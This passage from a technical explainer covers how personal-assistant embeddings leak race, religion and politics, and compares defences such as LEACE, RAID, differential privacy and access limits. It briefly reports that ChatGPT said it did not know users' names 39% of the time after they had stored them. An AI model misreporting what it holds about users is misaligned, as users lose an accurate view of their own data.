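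The warning about the adversary's score still holds. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that a newly trained probe could recover attributes after adversarial training, though less accurately than before. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports better protection than earlier methods on eight datasets. A company using any such method should still train new probes and test them on people from outside the original sample.

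### Linear erasure

Linear erasure edits embeddings after training. Suppose a linear probe for a racial minority has the weights *w* = (4, −2), as in the earlier test. The company can remove the part of each user's embedding *u* that lies in that direction:

*u*′ = *u* − [(*u* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*.

For Chloe, *u* · *w* is 3 and *w* · *w* is 20, so the company subtracts 0.15 × (4, −2) from (0.9, 0.3) and gets (0.3, 0.6). The probe now gives every user the same score, but the edit also changes their predicted opinions:

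| User | Embedding before | Embedding after | Predicted support for higher benefits, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.28, 0.56) | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Ben | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chloe | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Ben now appears to support higher benefits more than Ana does, the opposite of what they told the assistant. The damage is severe because the embedding had only two dimensions and lost one, whereas a 16-dimensional embedding would lose one of 16.

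A new probe can often find another direction that reveals the attribute. Iterative null-space projection therefore repeats the procedure until a new linear probe does no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues ran ten rounds of a similar procedure on their film embeddings. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 73% to 54%, while the typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Removing age lowered accuracy less, from 72% to 62%, and raised the error more, to 1.01. Random embeddings had an error of 1.26, so removing gender lost about 13% of the embeddings' advantage over random ones, and removing age lost about 34%.

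*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single calculation. It makes the covariance between the attribute and every coordinate zero. For a yes-or-no attribute, this means that members and non-members have the same average embedding. The formula is

*u*′ = *u* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*u* − μ),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. The calculation subtracts the average and rescales the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. *P* then picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ. After undoing the rescaling, the calculation subtracts that part from the original embedding. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the embeddings least.

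The company needs race labels to fit LEACE but not to apply it, so it could fit it with volunteers' labels and then apply it to everyone's embeddings. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the embedding's covariance with a chosen outcome. A team might use it to keep the embedding useful for predicting interest in news about gun laws.

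*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that non-linear classifiers may still recover an attribute after linear erasure. In the earlier example of a religious minority whose members supported both policies or neither, the groups' averages were already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a decision tree could still separate the groups.

### RAID

Feng and colleagues proposed RAID, a method for matching the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. After training the recommender normally, RAID calculates a central distribution between those of the groups. This central distribution is closer to those of larger groups and spread out enough to preserve differences between individuals. Further training pulls each group's embeddings towards this centre while continuing to improve recommendations. RAID recalculates the centre at intervals as the embeddings change.

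Feng and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: adding noise to the embeddings, adversarial training, and "attribute unlearning", which moves the groups closer together after training without using the original ratings. The table shows how well an attacker could predict gender from the embeddings of one recommendation model. The quality score, NDCG@10, is higher when an item the user chose appears nearer the top of the ten recommendations.

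| Defence | Films: attacker's balanced accuracy | Films: quality | Music (Last.fm): attacker's balanced accuracy | Music: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.054 | 71.6% | 0.054 |
| Noise | 73.4% | 0.007 | 67.8% | 0.043 |
| Attribute unlearning | 50.0% | 0.042 | 70.1% | 0.054 |
| Adversarial training | 51.8% | 0.047 | 98.2% | 0.052 |
| RAID | 50.0% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.053 |

With RAID, the attacker did no better than guessing in both cases. Recommendation quality fell by 13% for films and 2% for music, and by an average of 6% across all the tests. Adversarial training made gender much easier to predict from the music embeddings. One possible reason is that the encoder made gender clearer but in a form its adversary classified wrongly, which a new attacker could then learn to classify correctly.

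RAID did not always work so well. With another recommendation model on the same music data, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 73.1% to 64.4%. On the film embeddings, one type of attacker, a support vector machine, scored 41% after RAID. That is worse than guessing, but if the errors were consistent, an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 59% of the time.

The named attributes in these tests were gender and age, so the results may not carry over to race or religion. RAID also requires a separate objective for each attribute, and removing information about race would not necessarily remove information about religion.

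### What removal costs

When opinions differ between groups, removing all information about group membership also makes the opinions harder to predict. Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B support stricter gun laws. If the embedding reveals nothing about the group, any prediction based on it must say "supports" equally often for both groups. Predicting support for 55% of each group would mean at least 15% errors in each. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates of support:

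*e*_A + *e*_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

Here the minimum is 30 percentage points, and all of that error could fall on one group. The same calculation shows why an embedding that contains no information about party can't predict political opinions well. If 80% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's want stricter gun laws, the two parties' error rates must add up to at least 50 points.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) applied this bound in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* and tested removal on seven prediction tasks, after making the outcome rarer in one group. On a Dutch dataset, a probe's AUC for the protected attribute fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing. But the AUC for the main task also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71, and the gap in error rates between groups, for people with the same true outcome, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. That gap widened in four of the seven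 tasks and narrowed in the other three, including both chest X-ray tasks.

They had more success when they removed information about the group only among people with the same outcome. In the Dutch data, this kept the main task's AUC at 0.89 and reduced the error gap to 0.03, although a probe could still recover the attribute with an AUC of 0.68. For the example assistant, the equivalent would be to remove differences between racial groups among users who hold the same view on gun laws, while keeping the difference between groups in how common that view is. The embedding would still leak race, but mostly through the opinion the company wants to predict.

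Editing the embedding also leaves the other records unchanged. If the backups still contain the stance table and a year of old embeddings, a thief can use those instead.

### Why differential privacy does not prevent the inference

Differential privacy limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, a differentially private method *M* satisfies

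P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

for every set of possible results *S*. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Chloe's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%.

Differential privacy protects Chloe's contribution to the analysis, but it doesn't hide patterns in the population. Suppose a company uses it to train a race probe on data from a million volunteers. The probe will be almost the same whether or not Chloe took part. Someone who has her embedding can still feed it into the probe and get a 27% probability that she belongs to the minority.

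Adding enough noise to Chloe's own embedding would prevent the inference, but it would also hide the opinions the assistant needs. With Feng and colleagues' version of this defence, the attacker's accuracy on the film data fell by less than 2 percentage points, while recommendation quality fell by 87%.

### Limit what the embedding is used for

The company can keep the embedding for news and books but block it for questions about credit, housing, jobs and health. This avoids the trade-off in removing information from the embedding, because it stays intact for the uses where opinions are relevant. The company also doesn't need to know anyone's race to restrict its use this way.

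It is safer to list the functions that may read the embedding than those that may not, because a new function would otherwise get access by default. The assistant also has to recognise what a request is about, which can be unclear. For example, "Help me plan my move to Leeds" could involve housing, work and weekend activities. When the topic is unclear, the assistant should answer without the profile.

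The limit should cover only opinions and group numbers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, people wanted personalisation for 53% of employment questions, compared with 31% of legal ones. An assistant can use someone's CV and preferred location to find vacancies without using their politics.

Blocking the profile may not be enough, because the language model can infer a trait again from the current conversation, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found such inferences hard to erase. The company can test the barrier by asking for a credit card in three situations:

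| Test accounts | What comes before the request | What a consistent difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One in latent group 1, one in group 3 | Nothing | Some function still reads the profile |
| Two with no profile | Conversations expressing different views on policing | The model responds to the conversation |
| Two with no profile, with the card request handled separately | The same two conversations | Information from the conversation still gets through |

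In the third test, a separate process receives only the request and relevant facts, such as income and debts. If this removes the difference, the company should handle all such requests this way. But this may leave out something useful the user said earlier, so the assistant should ask for missing financial details instead of guessing them.

### Give users control

Users can correct a wrong opinion or refuse to have a profile, and the company may need their explicit consent. But a setting does little for people who don't know it exists. In Wang and colleagues' field study, 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know about its memory banks, including 55% of those whose banks contained something.

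After looking at their assistants' memories of them, 23% of participants wanted to edit those memories for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. Even so, 91% said they would keep using memory. After seeing how their assistants answered the questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The study did not check whether people acted on these intentions. Still, the drop suggests that a company should show users examples of personalised answers before asking for consent.

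The profile that users see should come directly from the database, not from the assistant's account of what it has stored. When users had put their names in ChatGPT's custom instructions, it still said 39% of the time that it did not know their names. Chloe's profile page could show the same list of stances she would receive if she asked for a copy of her data.

The company has to delete every copy in the inventory, including the backups. Even then, if Chloe deletes her view on abortion, an embedding refitted to her other answers may still predict it, so the company should also stop making that prediction.

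Opt-in is better than opt-out for political and religious profiles, because people who never find the settings will have no profile. But users may struggle to set detailed rules. When Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions for personalisation, 22% did not want it for work and 9% wanted it only for work. Others gave instructions too vague to follow, such as asking the chatbot to personalise "where a unique response is required". A few clear choices, such as "use my opinions to order the news", would be easier to understand. The company itself should still enforce the limits on credit, housing, jobs and health.

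### Two designs for the example assistant

One version of the assistant offers personalised political news. It keeps all 20 questions, asks for explicit consent, and lets only the news and book functions read the opinions. It drops the latent groups, since stated opinions are better reasons for choosing a story. The company doesn't try to remove race from the embeddings, so someone who stole one could still predict the user's race with 75% balanced accuracy. To reduce that risk, the company encrypts the embeddings and keeps backups for 30 days instead of a year.

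A second version recommends only films, novels and travel. It keeps eight questions about taste, deletes the old opinions and embeddings, and uses RAID to reduce the remaining information about race. Suppose a non-linear probe's balanced accuracy for race is 60% before RAID and 54% afterwards (invented figures). The 54% is a large improvement on 75%, but the company still needs to test for religion and check whether the probe predicts a few people's race with near certainty. The company also doesn't allow the embedding to be used for credit, housing, jobs or health.

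Each change calls for different tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Adding or dropping a question | Leakage of race, religion and politics from the refitted embedding, and the quality of recommendations |
| Applying or retraining a removal method | Fresh linear and non-linear probes on new people, leakage of other attributes, and error rates for each group |
| Letting another function read the embedding | Matched accounts, with requests that may use the profile and requests that may not |
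| Replacing the language model | Matched accounts and all three tests of the barrier |
| Changing the profile or deletion settings | Whether corrections change the answers and deletions reach every copy |
| Gaining many users from a new country or community | Leakage with suitable local labels, and differences in answers between groups |

The last row applies even if the software stays the same. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which an outcome was equally common in two groups and removed information about the group. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions was 0.02. When they tested the same models on data in which the outcome was much rarer in one group, the difference rose to 0.19.

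A company whose users don't come for politics should choose the second design, since it can provide most of its service without holding their political opinions. For a political news service, those opinions are useful enough to justify asking for them, but the service should use them only for the news and books that users agreed to.
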